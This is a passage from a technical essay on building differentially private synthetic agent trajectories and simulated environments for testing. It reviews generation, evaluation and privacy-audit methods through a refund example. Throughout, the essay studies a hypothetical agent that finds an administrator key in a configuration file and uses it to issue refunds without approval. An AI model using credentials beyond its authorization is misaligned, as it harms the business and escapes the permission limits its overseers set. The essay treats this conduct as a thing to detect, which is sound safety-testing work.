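If the shop knows what it wants to test, a much smaller table may be better. The shop could sort whole trajectories into a few categories: the token worked, the token failed and the agent asked a person, the token failed and the agent used another credential, or something else. Each trajectory adds 1 to only one category, so Laplace noise with a typical error of 1.4 is enough at ε = 1. If the agent used another credential in 14 trajectories, the published count will be within 3 of 14 95% of the time.

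The limits on how rare a behaviour can be apply to a procedure that discovers which behaviours exist and never invents one. They don't apply here, because the shop names the behaviours in advance and publishes a noisy count for each, even if the true count is zero. It can then write the refund tests by hand and use the noisy refund count to estimate how much weight to give them.

Sorting the trajectories could easily cause more error than the noise does. If a program wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary trajectories as key misuse, it adds 50 false cases to the 14 real ones. The shop also learns nothing about failures it didn't think to count. The pair table is more open-ended, but in varied 50-call trajectories the same 14 cases would add at most about 2 to any pair's count, and the noise would hide that increase.

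### What private records added in SYNAPSE

SYNAPSE, Chakraborty and Gupta's system for helping agents find tools in a large catalogue, combines noisy counts with text. A request served by one tool adds 1 to that tool's count, and a request served by four tools adds ½ to each of their counts, so every record contributes a vector of Euclidean length 1, as in the pair table. Chakraborty and Gupta also use DP-SGD to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter language model to write a request from a tool's public documentation.

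The noisy count determines how many artificial requests the model writes for each tool. When a new request arrives, the system measures how similar it is to each tool's documentation and to the closest artificial request for that tool. The tool's score is a weighted average of these two similarities, or just the similarity to the documentation if the tool has no artificial requests. The system then lists the five tools with the highest scores.

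The five simulated organisations held 4,306 records in total. In a real deployment, each organisation would add part of the noise before a protocol combined their data, and any three honest organisations would add enough. On the main catalogue of 2,159 tools at ε = 4, the share of requests with a correct tool in the top five (Hit@5) rose from 32.3% to 57.2% with the Jina embedding model, but only from 49.0% to 55.9% with Nomic, another embedding model. On a second catalogue, the gains were 3.1 and 4.4 points. All the Hit@5 results are for tools with usage records.

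Some of this gain would have been possible without private text. Chakraborty and Gupta also had the original language model, without any private training, write the same number of requests for each tool. Across two embedding models and four privacy budgets, SYNAPSE's Hit@5 was 3.6 to 16.2 points higher. But this public model still had the private counts to tell it how many requests to write. A later test with new queries, at ε = 4 with Jina, separates the contributions further:

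| Method | Private data used | Hit@5, tools with records | Hit@5, tools without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | None | 32.5% | 46.9% |
| Public model, equal requests for every tool | None | 41.2% | 53.2% |
| Public model, requests set by counts | Counts | 47.2% | 44.2% |
| Documentation, with counts added to the score | Counts | 53.1% | 35.5% |
| SYNAPSE | Counts and requests | 57.4% | 44.3% |
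| Public model, with counts also added to the score | Counts | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Real requests, no privacy | Requests | 58.9% | 49.0% |

Favouring popular tools accounts for much of the improvement. The best method for tools with records combines private counts with public text and uses half of SYNAPSE's ε. Chakraborty and Gupta thought of this combination after seeing the other results, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that noisy counts are worth the ε they use. The combination's weakness is that it ranks unused tools lower. SYNAPSE does this much less, and a public model that treats every tool equally doesn't do it at all.

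SYNAPSE's loss of about two points on tools without records may be partly due to the count noise. With Jina at ε = 4, noise gave artificial requests to between 257 and 266 of the 1,602 tools that had no records. All 81 tools with at least 20 records received requests, but only 29 to 38 of the 158 tools with a single record did, a share not much higher than for tools with none. A privacy guarantee for single records should make these last two groups hard to tell apart, but a trajectory generator would likewise leave out rarely used tools and include some that nobody used.

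The experiment provides little evidence about how customers write. Language models wrote the "private" requests, so a public model could probably imitate them more easily than it could imitate Dana. Private training might add more with real requests, or it might add less because they are messier and harder to learn under noise.

For a small set of well-documented tools, usage records may add nothing. *Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) describes a different system, also called SYNAPSE, which can share noisy success rates as well as counts. All of its experiments ran without the noise. On 14 tools from τ-bench's shop, an agent chose the right call 59.6% of the time by itself, 67.9% with documentation in the system's format, and 66.3% when shared experience was added to that documentation. The 40-tool shop is closer to this case than to a catalogue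 of 2,159 tools. Still, a tester may need to know how often agents choose the wrong tool, even if an agent can choose the right one without that information.

### When the public model departs from the statistics

Once the shop has published its counts, the public model still has to follow them. *Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators* (Bouzid, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with card payments, using PersonaLedger, a simulator that combines a language model with a rule-based financial program (*PersonaLedger*, 2026).

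Bouzid and colleagues started with about 24 million transactions by 2,000 people. They summarised each person in 27 statistics, including age, income, the share of purchases made online and the share that were fraudulent. They used AIM, an established DP method for tables, to generate artificial profiles from these summaries, and then used PersonaLedger to generate transactions for each profile. For comparison, they used AIM to generate transactions directly, with 12 fields each. They then trained a fraud detector on each artificial dataset and tested it on transactions from the original data.

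The results below are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent transaction above a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles, then PersonaLedger | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Transactions directly from AIM | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

PersonaLedger did not improve as ε increased, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. Bouzid and colleagues blame the language model's assumptions about typical customers. Simulated purchases clustered between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., with too few at night. About 80% of the simulated customers were retired, compared with about 50% in the original data. PersonaLedger reproduced simple fields such as gender and day of the week accurately.

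The comparison is somewhat unfair to PersonaLedger. Its detector learned from about 5,000 transactions, while the direct method started from 80,000 training transactions with extra fraud cases. The direct method also seems to protect single transactions instead of whole people, which is a weaker guarantee at the same ε. Not all of the private statistics reached the final output, so the language model can't have caused every error. The "real" data were also simulated. The score of 0.70 is somewhat doubtful too, since the test sample contained only about 130 fraud cases and the result got worse with more accurate profiles.

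The drift is still a serious warning for the shop. Suppose its noisy counts show that agents ask a person after 60% of token errors, but a public model writes that ending 90% of the time because a well-behaved agent would ask. The artificial trajectories would then make the shop's agent look safer than it is.

Bouzid and colleagues suggest constraining the model's output or rejecting samples to restore the right distribution, though they didn't test either. Out of 100 drafts, the shop could keep all ten in which the agent doesn't ask and 15 of the 90 in which it does, so that the agent again asks in 60% of the drafts kept. This uses no privacy budget, because it compares the drafts only with counts that are already public. But rejection corrects only what the shop has counted, and it can't produce an ending that the public model never writes. The shop could get such endings by having a program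 choose the ending from the noisy counts and using the model only to write the text.

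## Running an agent in an invented environment

A generator that writes a trajectory as text has to invent the refund tool's error message, keep track of the failed refund, and repeat customer C-4471's order correctly 9,000 tokens later. Ordinary software does all of this reliably. The shop can therefore use DP only for a short description of the situation, build a small simulated shop to match it, and record an agent carrying out the task there as the artificial trajectory.

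### From a description to a recorded run

1. A DP method produces a short description, such as "A customer wants a refund. The support token can't issue refunds, but a configuration file contains a key that can."
2. A language model turns the description into a specification that lists customers, orders, files, permissions, the written policy and the people who can approve refunds.
3. A program creates the database, files and credentials from the specification.
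4. Test scripts check that the situation works as described.
5. An agent receives the customer's message and works on the task, while a language model plays the customer.
6. A program records every message, call and result.

To get the descriptions, the shop can have a language model on its own servers summarise each real trajectory. The guarantee for single trajectories still holds if each summary depends on only one trajectory and a DP method for short texts then produces the descriptions from the summaries. With the private-prediction settings from earlier, the shop would get 1,000 short descriptions instead of five full trajectories, and could run the agent on each description as often as it liked. A rare situation would still appear among the descriptions only if enough real trajectories included it.

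Running the agent for longer uses no additional privacy budget. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generated 34,376 trajectories without DP by having agents solve tasks in constructed environments. The trajectories with at least five tool calls averaged 30,466 tokens.

*Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a simulated computer from a few sentences about an invented person, such as a financial advisor. A language model expands these sentences into a profile that includes her employer, current projects and file-naming habits. It then plans every file on her computer, with a date and a list of the earlier files it draws on. An agent creates the files in that order, so a workbook of forecasts exists before the investment models that cite it. The 1,000 computers built this way contain about 112 files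 each, on average.

The agent under test must not see the specification, because a sentence about a tempting key would reveal the test. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, the generator similarly keeps a plan for each task that auditors can consult but the agent and the simulated user don't see. The plan doesn't limit which tools the agent can use.

### What the software guarantees

In the refund case, running real programs secures some of the necessary relations, but the tester has to specify the others.

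| Relation | What secures it |
|---|---|
| The search and the order show the same customer ID | Both calls read one database |
| The order shows a refund after the agent makes one | The refund tool changes the database |
| The error message matches the token's permissions | The payment program checks the token first |
| The configuration file's checksum is right | A program calculates it from the file |
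| The support token can't issue refunds, but the administrator key can | The specification |
| The agent has a reason to open the configuration file | The specification |
| The policy doesn't authorize the agent to use the key | The specification |
| A person can approve the refund and replies when asked | The specification |
| The grader can tell an approved refund from an unauthorized one | The specification |

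An agent can still type C-4417 by mistake. The search then returns another customer or nothing, as it would in a real shop, so the mismatch is the agent's error, not a fault in the test.

Software doesn't enforce consistency between facts that are stated only in prose. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the agent's activity log puts the review of a client's investment policy on 29 January, the day before the first draft is due on 30 January. In the invented shop, the written policy could similarly contradict the return period in the customer's order confirmation. The builder can avoid this by storing each such fact once, as a field, and having a program insert it wherever it appears.

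### Credentials that work only in the invented shop

An invented shop can issue credentials that work, unlike the surrogate keys in a redacted log. When the shop starts, its payment program generates two random strings and stores their permissions. One is a support token that can read orders, and the other is an administrator key that can also issue refunds. Both have realistic formats, and they are safe to publish because neither gives access to anything outside the test.

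Before any agent runs, scripts should try four things:

- A refund with the support token must fail and leave the database unchanged.
- A refund with the administrator key must succeed.
- A request for approval must reach the simulated manager, and the agent must be able to complete the refund once the manager agrees.
- A run in which the agent does nothing must not get the same grade as a run in which it asks for approval.

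The payment program should also record which credential the agent used for each refund. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which generates customer-service trajectories, translated written policies into small Python tests and ran them on the record of each proposed sequence of calls. The shop could write a test that fails if a refund uses the administrator key without an earlier approval. The test has to run after the agent has acted, so that the agent can still choose whether to use the key without approval.

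### The privacy condition

None of these steps uses any privacy budget, provided the builder, the simulated tools and the filters see only DP outputs and public material. Let M(D) be the DP description, P the public material and R some randomness that doesn't depend on the logs. The trajectory is then

$$T = f(M(D), P, R),$$

and it has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the description, whatever f does. If the builder also looks at something else from the logs, g(D), then the guarantee requires g to satisfy DP too, and its budget adds to the first. A list of real file names doesn't satisfy DP, since one customer's trajectory can add a name that would otherwise never appear.

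Here "public" means that the material doesn't come from the protected trajectories. For a guarantee about customers, the shop can usually count its tool definitions, written policy and payment software as public, even if it keeps them secret for commercial reasons.

Ge and colleagues' method would meet the condition if a DP description replaced the invented person. The language model would make up the names, files and orders, and the agent that creates the files would download only documents already on the web. If the model has learned from the shop's logs, it must have done so with DP.

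*Understanding by Reconstruction* describes a pipeline that would break the condition. It turns finished software projects into trajectories that show how an agent might have written them. To keep the language model from inventing facts, the pipeline gives it each project's real directory tree and a map of which files depend on which. It also replaces the simulated result of every file-reading call with the file's actual contents. This is harmless for those projects because they are public. On the shop's files, the pipeline would copy a folder named "dreyes" and the real administrator key into the artificial trajectory.

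*ToolSpace* would break the privacy guarantee in a less obvious way. It reuses recorded results for tools that only look things up, and reconstructs starting states from what such tools returned, including the results of calls that fetch emails. Its sources are openly licensed, but if the shop used the same method, it would copy Dana's messages into the test. The map of which call follows which also comes directly from the trajectories. The shop could replace the map with a noisy table of call pairs, and the recorded results with an invented database.

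A company could easily break the condition by accident. Many companies have a test copy of their own software, which would make an excellent environment unless someone filled its database from the live one. An engineer would also break the condition by reading Dana's log to find out why the invented refund behaves oddly, then editing the specification to match.

Williams and colleagues' simulator produced tool results that a model could hardly distinguish from real ones, but only when it had resources such as the original trajectory and a database of past tool calls. A DP pipeline can't give a simulator these resources when they come from customers' logs, so a purely simulated environment would probably be much less convincing.

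### Executed and simulated tools

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists four ways to generate trajectories: rewriting existing ones, letting an agent interact with an environment, searching over several possible continuations, and having a model simulate the interaction. Rewriting needs the original trajectories, so it would break the privacy condition. The other three can work from public material and a DP description.

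The main choice is then whether a program or a language model produces the tool results. Three generators without DP show the difference:

| | Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN* | Prabhakar and colleagues | Crouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Real services on 495 servers | 28 programs from τ-bench | Definitions only; a language model invents the results |
| State | Whatever each service stores | Shop and airline databases | None; references link the calls |
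| Main checks | Rules for broken runs; ratings by a language model | Final database and required answers | A model reconstructs the calls; another judges the conversation |
| Measured failures | 43% of 871 servers had faulty tools | 30% of tasks and 33% of runs failed | Rejection rate not reported |

*TOUCAN* contains about 1.5 million trajectories. Xu and colleagues began with roughly 2,800 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. They kept the 871 that agents could reach remotely without a password or key, then tried the tools and narrowed the set to 495 servers. The tool results are authentic, but the selection removed the services most useful for testing permissions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed widely used ones such as GitHub. Real services also change, so the same search may later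 return different results, and a tester can't easily reset them between runs.

Authentic results don't ensure that the agent finishes its task. In a sample record from Xu and colleagues, the agent used only a third of the required tools and got a completeness score of 2 out of 5. The dataset includes such ratings so that users can select better trajectories.

Prabhakar and colleagues had more control because they used τ-bench's databases. They had a model propose a task with a sequence of correct calls, then ran the calls to check that they worked and followed the policy. Several language models then judged whether the calls did what the customer asked. With feedback and several attempts, 70% of the tasks passed, compared with 28% without feedback. An agent then talked to a simulated customer, and in 67% of these simulations it reached the right final state and gave the required answers.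 If the 70% and 67% both apply to tasks, about 47% of proposed tasks produced a usable trajectory.

The simulated customer also caused errors, because over a long conversation it could drift from its instructions or give in to the agent. Prabhakar and colleagues had the model write four candidate replies and choose the one that best followed the instructions. On τ-bench's shop tasks, this lowered the variance of GPT-4o's success rate over five trials from 11.1 to 2.6. A refund test needs a similar safeguard, because a customer who suddenly says "use whatever key you like" would change what the test measures.

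Crouse and colleagues' method needs no servers or databases. To check a conversation, they give a model only the customer's request and the tool definitions, and ask it to write the calls again. They discard the conversation if the new calls are missing any basic value from the original ones. This catches requests that don't match the calls, but it runs before the model invents any results, so it can't catch a refund that later disappears. On a tool-use benchmark, a model scored 28.5% when trained on data filtered with this check and 25.4% when trained on data generated without it. This is evidence that the check helps training, but it doesn't show whether the conversations are consistent enough for a test. Crouse and colleagues expect their method to do worse than one that uses a working environment, where such an environment is available.

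In a rough comparison by Dong and colleagues, a model trained with simulated tool feedback averaged 4.0% across seven benchmarks, while four models from projects that build environments averaged between 7.8% and 9.2%. The original model scored 7.2% without any of this training. The methods differ in other ways, and most of the individual scores were close to zero, so this is weak evidence against simulation.

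Simulation makes more tools available. *ASTRA* (2026) combines real services with emulated tools and draws on documentation for 19,036 tools, while *TOUCAN* has just over 2,000. The shop would probably be best served by a mixture of programs and simulation. Programs should handle orders, refunds, files and permissions, where a contradiction would ruin the test, and a language model could write a courier's tracking page. Only 22.5% of the 804 environments in *ToolSpace* contained a tool that could change anything, so a developer may need fewer databases than one would expect from the number of tools.

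### Filters that remove the behaviour under test

Most of these generators produce training data, so they keep successful runs and discard failures, which is the wrong filter for a safety test. Xu and colleagues drop trajectories in which a tool response fails, which would remove every refund case when it reached the token error. They also make some tasks impossible by removing the necessary tools, but they keep only the runs with no tool calls, so the data would exclude any agent that looked for a way around the missing tools.

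Worse, Prabhakar and colleagues' filter could keep a trajectory in which the agent misuses the administrator key and discard one in which it waits for an approval that never comes. If the target database contains a refund but doesn't record the credential used, only the first agent reaches the target. *EnvFactory* (2026), which builds executable environments, removes redundant tool calls from its trajectories. In the refund case, this could delete the failed refund call and the call that read the configuration file, since neither belongs to the approved solution.

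The shop should instead filter on whether the environment worked. It should keep a run, whatever the agent did, if the support token failed for the right reason, the manager replied, and the customer followed the instructions. *ToolSpace* tests its environments by repeating each recorded sequence of calls from the starting state and keeping only those that pass every check. The shop could do the same with its four scripts, as long as the checks count the token error as correct.

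### What an invented shop leaves out

An invented file system is likely to be tidier than a real one. Ge and colleagues' 112 files may be enough for one person's project, but a real company's server can contain years of abandoned scripts, old backups and settings that nobody remembers changing. Developers can plant mistakes on purpose, but only the kinds that a person thinks of or a model generates. Ge and colleagues, for example, include a client's account summary that reports 18% in international investments when the individual holdings add up to 16.3%, and a junior colleague who mixes up units.

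This matters for the refund case because an agent is more likely to find the key among three files than among 30,000. The shop could publish noisy statistics about its file systems, such as the typical number of files in a folder, and build the invented environment to match. This would use some privacy budget if the statistics came from the logs, and it would reproduce the amount of clutter but not the specific oddities that caused an incident.

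The original agent's mistakes also disappear. It may have misread the error message, or lost track of the policy after making 150 calls on other problems. A description of the situation contains none of this, and a newer agent in a fresh environment may simply ask the manager.

An incident may therefore not recur. If an agent misuses the key with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing at least one misuse in n runs is

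$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If misuse occurs in 2% of runs (p = 2%), the shop needs 35 runs for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and 149 for a 95% chance. If 149 runs contain no misuse, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate in this invented environment is below about 2%, but the rate in the real shop could be quite different.

An interactive test doesn't need the incident to recur, because it puts a new agent in the environment and observes what that agent does. A replay test needs a history in which the configuration file has been opened, but the history doesn't need to include the misuse. If no agent opens the file, an engineer can script that call and let the software return the contents. The history stays consistent, but it includes a step that the agent didn't choose.

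### What environments cost

Crouse and colleagues estimate that each conversation costs about $0.015, including rejected ones, or $75 for 5,000. Running agents in detailed environments can take far more computing. Ge and colleagues' simulations each cover a month of office work and average over 8 hours and 2,000 turns, so 1,000 of them take more than 8,000 hours of agent time. Handling a refund takes only a few calls, and most of its cost would come from building and checking the shop.

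People may have to do some of that checking. Dong and colleagues had three experts spend two days reviewing tasks and grading scripts for two harder benchmarks, after the tasks had passed automatic replay checks. The final benchmarks contain 398 tasks in total.

The shop can avoid building a new environment for each test by reusing one and changing the customer, order, permissions and location of the key. However, an unclear sentence in the shared policy could then affect every test, and 1,000 runs in one invented shop would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in a differently organised one.

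## Measuring usefulness and leakage

Before the shop gives its synthetic trajectories to an auditor, it needs to know whether they would work as tests and whether they reveal anything about Dana. Reading a few samples won't answer either question, and some of the better measurements use up privacy budget.

### Scoring a set of trajectories

SynAE, Wang and colleagues' framework for evaluating test data, compares a set of artificial trajectories with a set of real ones. These are the scores that matter most for tool use:

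- The validity rate is the share of trajectories whose tool calls or final answer accomplish the task. A language model judges this unless the developer supplies a program that can.
- Tool-usage match compares how often each tool appears in the two sets.
- k-step planning match compares which tool comes next after the same k − 1 calls.
- Task-difficulty difference is the gap between an agent's success rates on artificial and real tasks, averaged over several agents.
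- Ranking agreement is the correlation between the agents' order on the artificial tasks and their order on the real ones.

Tool-usage match is a total variation distance. If p and q are the shares of calls that go to each tool f in the two sets, it is

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_f |p_f - q_f|.$$

Despite the name "match", 0 is the best score and 1 the worst. For planning, the same distance applies to the next call after each possible history h:

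$$\sum_h w_h \, \text{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid h),\, q(\cdot \mid h)\big).$$

The paper defines the weight w as the number of real sequences that begin with h, but its reported scores are all below 1, so the scores presumably use w divided by the total.

Suppose the shop compares 100 real refund trajectories with 100 artificial ones. In every trajectory, the agent finds the customer, fetches the order, tries a refund that fails, and makes one more call.

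| Previous call | Next call, real | Next call, artificial | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find customer | Get order 100% | Get order 100% | 0 |
| Get order | Refund 100% | Refund 100% | 0 |
| Refund | Ask a person 60%, read a file 40% | Ask a person 90%, read a file 10% | 0.3 |

Each previous call accounts for a third of the real pairs, so the 2-step planning score is 0.1. The tool-usage score is even better, at 0.075, because only 30 of the 400 calls go to a different tool. Both scores look close to perfect, although the synthetic agents search files only a quarter as often as the real ones. If the generator left out all 14 cases of key misuse among 19,000 trajectories, each score would change by less than 0.001. Neither score depends on the arguments of the calls, so both would stay the same if every refund went to the wrong customer.

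To measure task difficulty, Wang and colleagues give an agent the history up to each turn and have it continue. A language model then judges whether the agent's calls do the same thing as the ones in the reference trajectory. They did this for real tasks and for two artificial sets from the same generator at different temperatures:

| Tasks | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Difficulty difference | Ranking agreement |
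|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 63.6% | 96.0% | | |
| Artificial, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56.4% | 64.4% | 0.13 | 1 |
| Artificial, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32.0% | 29.7% | 0.33 | 0.5 |

At the higher temperature, agents 2 and 3 swap ranks. A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the tasks are hard, because an agent also fails if the reference trajectory is wrong.

### What the scores detected

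Wang and colleagues used three existing benchmarks as the "real" data: 225 conversations about tourist attractions (T1), 200 tool-use tasks (BFCL), and 260 planning questions without tool calls (ACP). They then damaged the data in known ways and checked whether the scores reflected the damage.

Replacing correct tool inputs with wrong ones lowered the validity rate roughly in proportion to the share of trajectories changed. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, agreed fairly well with people on 100 attraction samples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It was less reliable on the planning questions, where it accepted only 62.7% of the answers even with no words masked. A model that can't solve a problem is poor at judging answers to it, so the shop's judge would have to understand which token permits refunds.

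In another experiment, a language model filled in masked words in the instructions. More masking made the attraction conversations more varied but less like the originals. Duplicating conversations made the set worse on both counts. In the extreme case, where all 225 instructions came from one conversation, precision for the final outputs was still 0.992 because nearly every output resembled a real one, but recall was 0.004.

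The agents' rankings were more stable. On T1, the three agents kept their order at four of the five masking levels from 10% to 90%, although their tool-use patterns shifted. Wang and colleagues explain that stronger models still beat weaker ones when the tasks change. Stable rankings would be useful to a business that only wants to know which of two agents to use.

The evidence for it is thin, though. With three agents and no ties, a random order scores 0.5 or better half the time. The planning distances on T1 were also small, at most 0.17 for sequences of three calls. On BFCL they were around 0.6, and ranking agreement was 0.5 at every masking level. Even the set built from a single conversation scored a perfect 1 on T1, so a good ranking score is weak evidence that the tasks cover the real ones. The rankings also measure only competence, and a more capable agent could be more or less likely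 to use the administrator key.

### The relabelling case

The clearest demonstration that one score isn't enough comes from Wang and colleagues, who simulated a company with lopsided data. They chose four types of attraction (cultural, sporting, culinary and guided) and discarded 90% of the conversations that contained them, which lowered the diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48.

They first tried the quick fix described earlier, swapping topic words such as "art" for "sporting". Diversity rose to 0.65, but the rest of each conversation still fit the old request. They then used NVIDIA NeMo, a commercial data-generation tool, with three language models to generate new conversations about the missing types.

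| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided real data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Topic words swapped | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Word swapping had the highest fidelity of the four repairs but the worst validity, so fidelity alone would have been a poor basis for choosing among them. The strongest model's scores fell very little on any of the three measures. Each number is an average of several rescaled scores, so 0.82 doesn't mean that exactly 18% of the trajectories failed.

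The shop could easily make the same mistake. If it has too few permission errors, it might change "card declined" to "permission denied" in some tool results, but the agent's next message would still ask the customer for another card.

Fidelity also seems to measure resemblance to the lopsided data, since those data score 1.0. A generator that filled the gap perfectly would therefore score lower. A tester who wants more rare failures than the logs contain can expect fidelity to fall.

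None of these generators used DP, so the shop can't infer from this case how good its private trajectories would be. SynAE scores only recorded trajectories, and Wang and colleagues leave interactive environments to future work.

Every usefulness score needs a baseline, as one result from Sun and colleagues' evaluation of DP generators shows. They trained classifiers on synthetic versions of legal cases. At ε = 0.5, all three classifiers trained on the output of Aug-PE, the version of Private Evolution for text, scored 51.4%, the same as always guessing the most common answer. No DP method did significantly better than that on this dataset. The problem would be worse for the shop, because a detector that never reports key misuse would correctly classify about 99.9% of its 19,000 trajectories.

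### Measurement uses privacy budget

Measuring validity and diversity requires only the synthetic data, so it is post-processing. Computing the other scores also requires the real logs. Ponomareva and colleagues say that any analysis of sensitive data, even a count or a variance, should itself satisfy DP.

If the shop publishes the exact tool-usage match, an attacker who knows every trajectory except Dana's can calculate the score with and without the calls they suspect she caused, and see which result equals the published one. Few attackers know that much, but DP's guarantee is supposed to hold even against one who does, and publishing an exact score doesn't provide that guarantee.

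Choosing settings by fidelity also leaks information about the logs, though less obviously. Suppose the shop generates 20 artificial sets, each at ε = 1, and publishes the one that most resembles its logs. The choice depends on the private data, so the shop can't count only the winning run's ε. Under basic composition, the 20 runs use a total ε of 20, and the comparison adds more. Private selection methods can reduce the total to a small multiple of one run's ε, but the shop has to plan for them from the start. A rule such as "publish only if fidelity exceeds 0.9" also leaks information, because publishing the set reveals that its score exceeded 0.9.

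Tuning SYNAPSE on a separate release from the same records doubles its privacy budget. Chakraborty and Gupta explain that the doubled budget covers one round of tuning and one published release, and only if the tuning queries are public or don't depend on the private records. Their simulator also logs how many records each training step drew. The privacy calculation doesn't cover that log, so a real deployment would have to keep it secret.

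If the shop has already published noisy counts of tools and pairs, it can compare the artificial trajectories with those counts without using more of its privacy budget, although the comparison will partly measure the noise. Choosing settings on public trajectories such as SWE-chat's also uses none of the budget, but the best settings for coding sessions may not suit refunds.

Or it can add noise to the score. SynAE's recall metric counts a real trajectory as covered if an artificial one is closer to it than its k-th nearest real neighbour. Removing Dana's trajectory can change that distance for many others, which makes the score hard to protect. If the distance is fixed instead, removing her trajectory changes the number of covered trajectories by at most 1. At ε = 0.1, the noise is then typically about 14 trajectories, which hardly matters in a log of 19,000.

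### Testing whether a record was in the logs

A membership-inference test measures leakage by having an attacker use the published output to guess whether a given record was in the private dataset. If the guesses are no better than chance, this particular attack has found no leak.

Sun and colleagues designed such a test for an attacker who sees only the artificial text and not the model that wrote it:

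1. They pick unusual records as targets, such as the 1% whose embeddings are farthest from the rest, because these should be the hardest to hide.
2. They put a third of the remaining records in a private pool and the rest in an auxiliary pool, which represents what an attacker could find elsewhere.
3. They draw 100 private datasets from the private pool. Each has a 50% chance of including a randomly chosen target.
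4. A DP generator produces an artificial dataset from each one.
5. They train a simple word-sequence model on each artificial dataset and calculate the probability it gives to the target's text.
6. They subtract the average probability from four reference models trained on the auxiliary pool. Two of these models saw the target and two did not. This corrects for text that is easy to predict anyway.
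7. If the difference is above some threshold, they guess that the target was in the private dataset.

The definition of DP limits how well this can work. Let α be the share of absent records that the attack wrongly flags and β the share of included records that it misses. Applying the definition to the event "the attack flags the record" gives

$$1-\beta \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta.$$

Solving this for ε, and doing the same for records the attack doesn't flag, gives the smallest ε consistent with the attack:

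$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\beta-\delta}{\alpha},\ \ln\frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{\beta},\ 0\right\}.$$

Suppose an attack flags 30% of the included trajectories and 10% of the absent ones. The estimate of ε is then ln 3, or about 1.1, which exceeds a guarantee of ε = 1. But if the test used only 50 trajectories of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates are roughly 18 to 45% and 3 to 22%. Because these intervals overlap, the result would justify checking the software but wouldn't prove a violation.

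### What the audit found

Sun and colleagues estimated ε for 32 combinations of dataset, generator and privacy level, running the attack 50 times for each. The estimate stayed well below the promised ε at most thresholds. In 5 of the 32 combinations, it exceeded the promised ε at some threshold, even by a criterion meant to be conservative. Four of these were at extreme thresholds, where one of the error rates is estimated from about five records. The fifth was Aug-PE on financial news, where the estimate exceeded a promised ε of 0.5 by about 0.1.

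That could easily be chance, because the researchers checked 81 thresholds in every combination, and the 50 repetitions aren't independent, since they drew on the same pool of about 150 records. The researchers suggest that the generator's earlier exposure to the records during pre-training may be the cause. That doesn't quite work if a coin toss decides which targets go into the private dataset, because the generator has then seen included and absent targets equally often. A mistake in the software or the privacy calculation would be more worrying, and this audit can't rule it out.

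The attack's overall success followed no clear pattern either. Sun and colleagues report it as an AUC, which here is the probability that an included record gets a higher score than an absent one. Without privacy noise, the attack's AUC against DP fine-tuning on financial news reached 0.82, so the attack can detect a real leak. With noise, its AUC on posts about drug side effects was 0.39 at ε = 4 and 0.58 at ε = 0.5, though the attack should do worse at the smaller ε. An AUC of 0.39 is also worse than guessing, which gives 0.5, so much of this is probably sampling error.

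They also attacked classifiers trained on the artificial posts. At ε = 2, three attacks reached AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 against classifiers trained directly on the real posts with the same ε. Both leaks are small, but a company shouldn't assume that training on artificial data always leaks less than private training on the real data.

The shop would have to be careful about running this audit on its own logs, because each of the 100 artificial datasets comes from real trajectories and the result depends on which ones are outliers. The shop could keep the results internal or run the audit on similar public data.

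### Planting invented records

Planted records, often called canaries, avoid some of these problems. The shop could audit its generator as follows:

1. An engineer writes 100 invented trajectories, each with a made-up customer, an unusual request and a random key.
2. A program tosses a coin for each one and adds it to the logs if the coin lands heads.
3. The shop runs its whole pipeline once, including any filters and repairs.
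4. An auditor who doesn't know the coin tosses gives each invented trajectory a score, for example by searching the output for its key and its unusual phrases, or with a word-sequence model like Sun and colleagues'.
5. The auditor guesses which trajectories the program added, and the shop counts the correct guesses.

At ε = 1, an attacker can be at most 73% certain, so on average at most 73 of the 100 guesses can be right. If the auditor gets 90 right, the software or the privacy calculation is almost certainly wrong. Liu and colleagues planted five secrets in their private code, which would be far too few for such an estimate.

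One run takes much less compute than 100. The keys are random, so no public model can have seen them before. Because the auditor needs only the list of invented trajectories and the DP output, publishing the result is post-processing if the DP guarantee holds. If the guarantee covers customers instead of single trajectories, the program should toss one coin per invented customer to decide whether to include all of that customer's trajectories or none.

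The design of the planted records strongly affects what the test can detect. A fine-tuned model may memorise a random key without printing it, because the key has little relevance to ordinary refund trajectories. The search then finds nothing, even though someone with access to the model might extract the key. An odd but natural request, such as a refund for a lamp in a lighthouse, may leave more of a trace in the text. But the public model could also generate that request without having seen the planted record, which makes correct guesses harder to interpret.

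### Why a passed audit doesn't prove privacy

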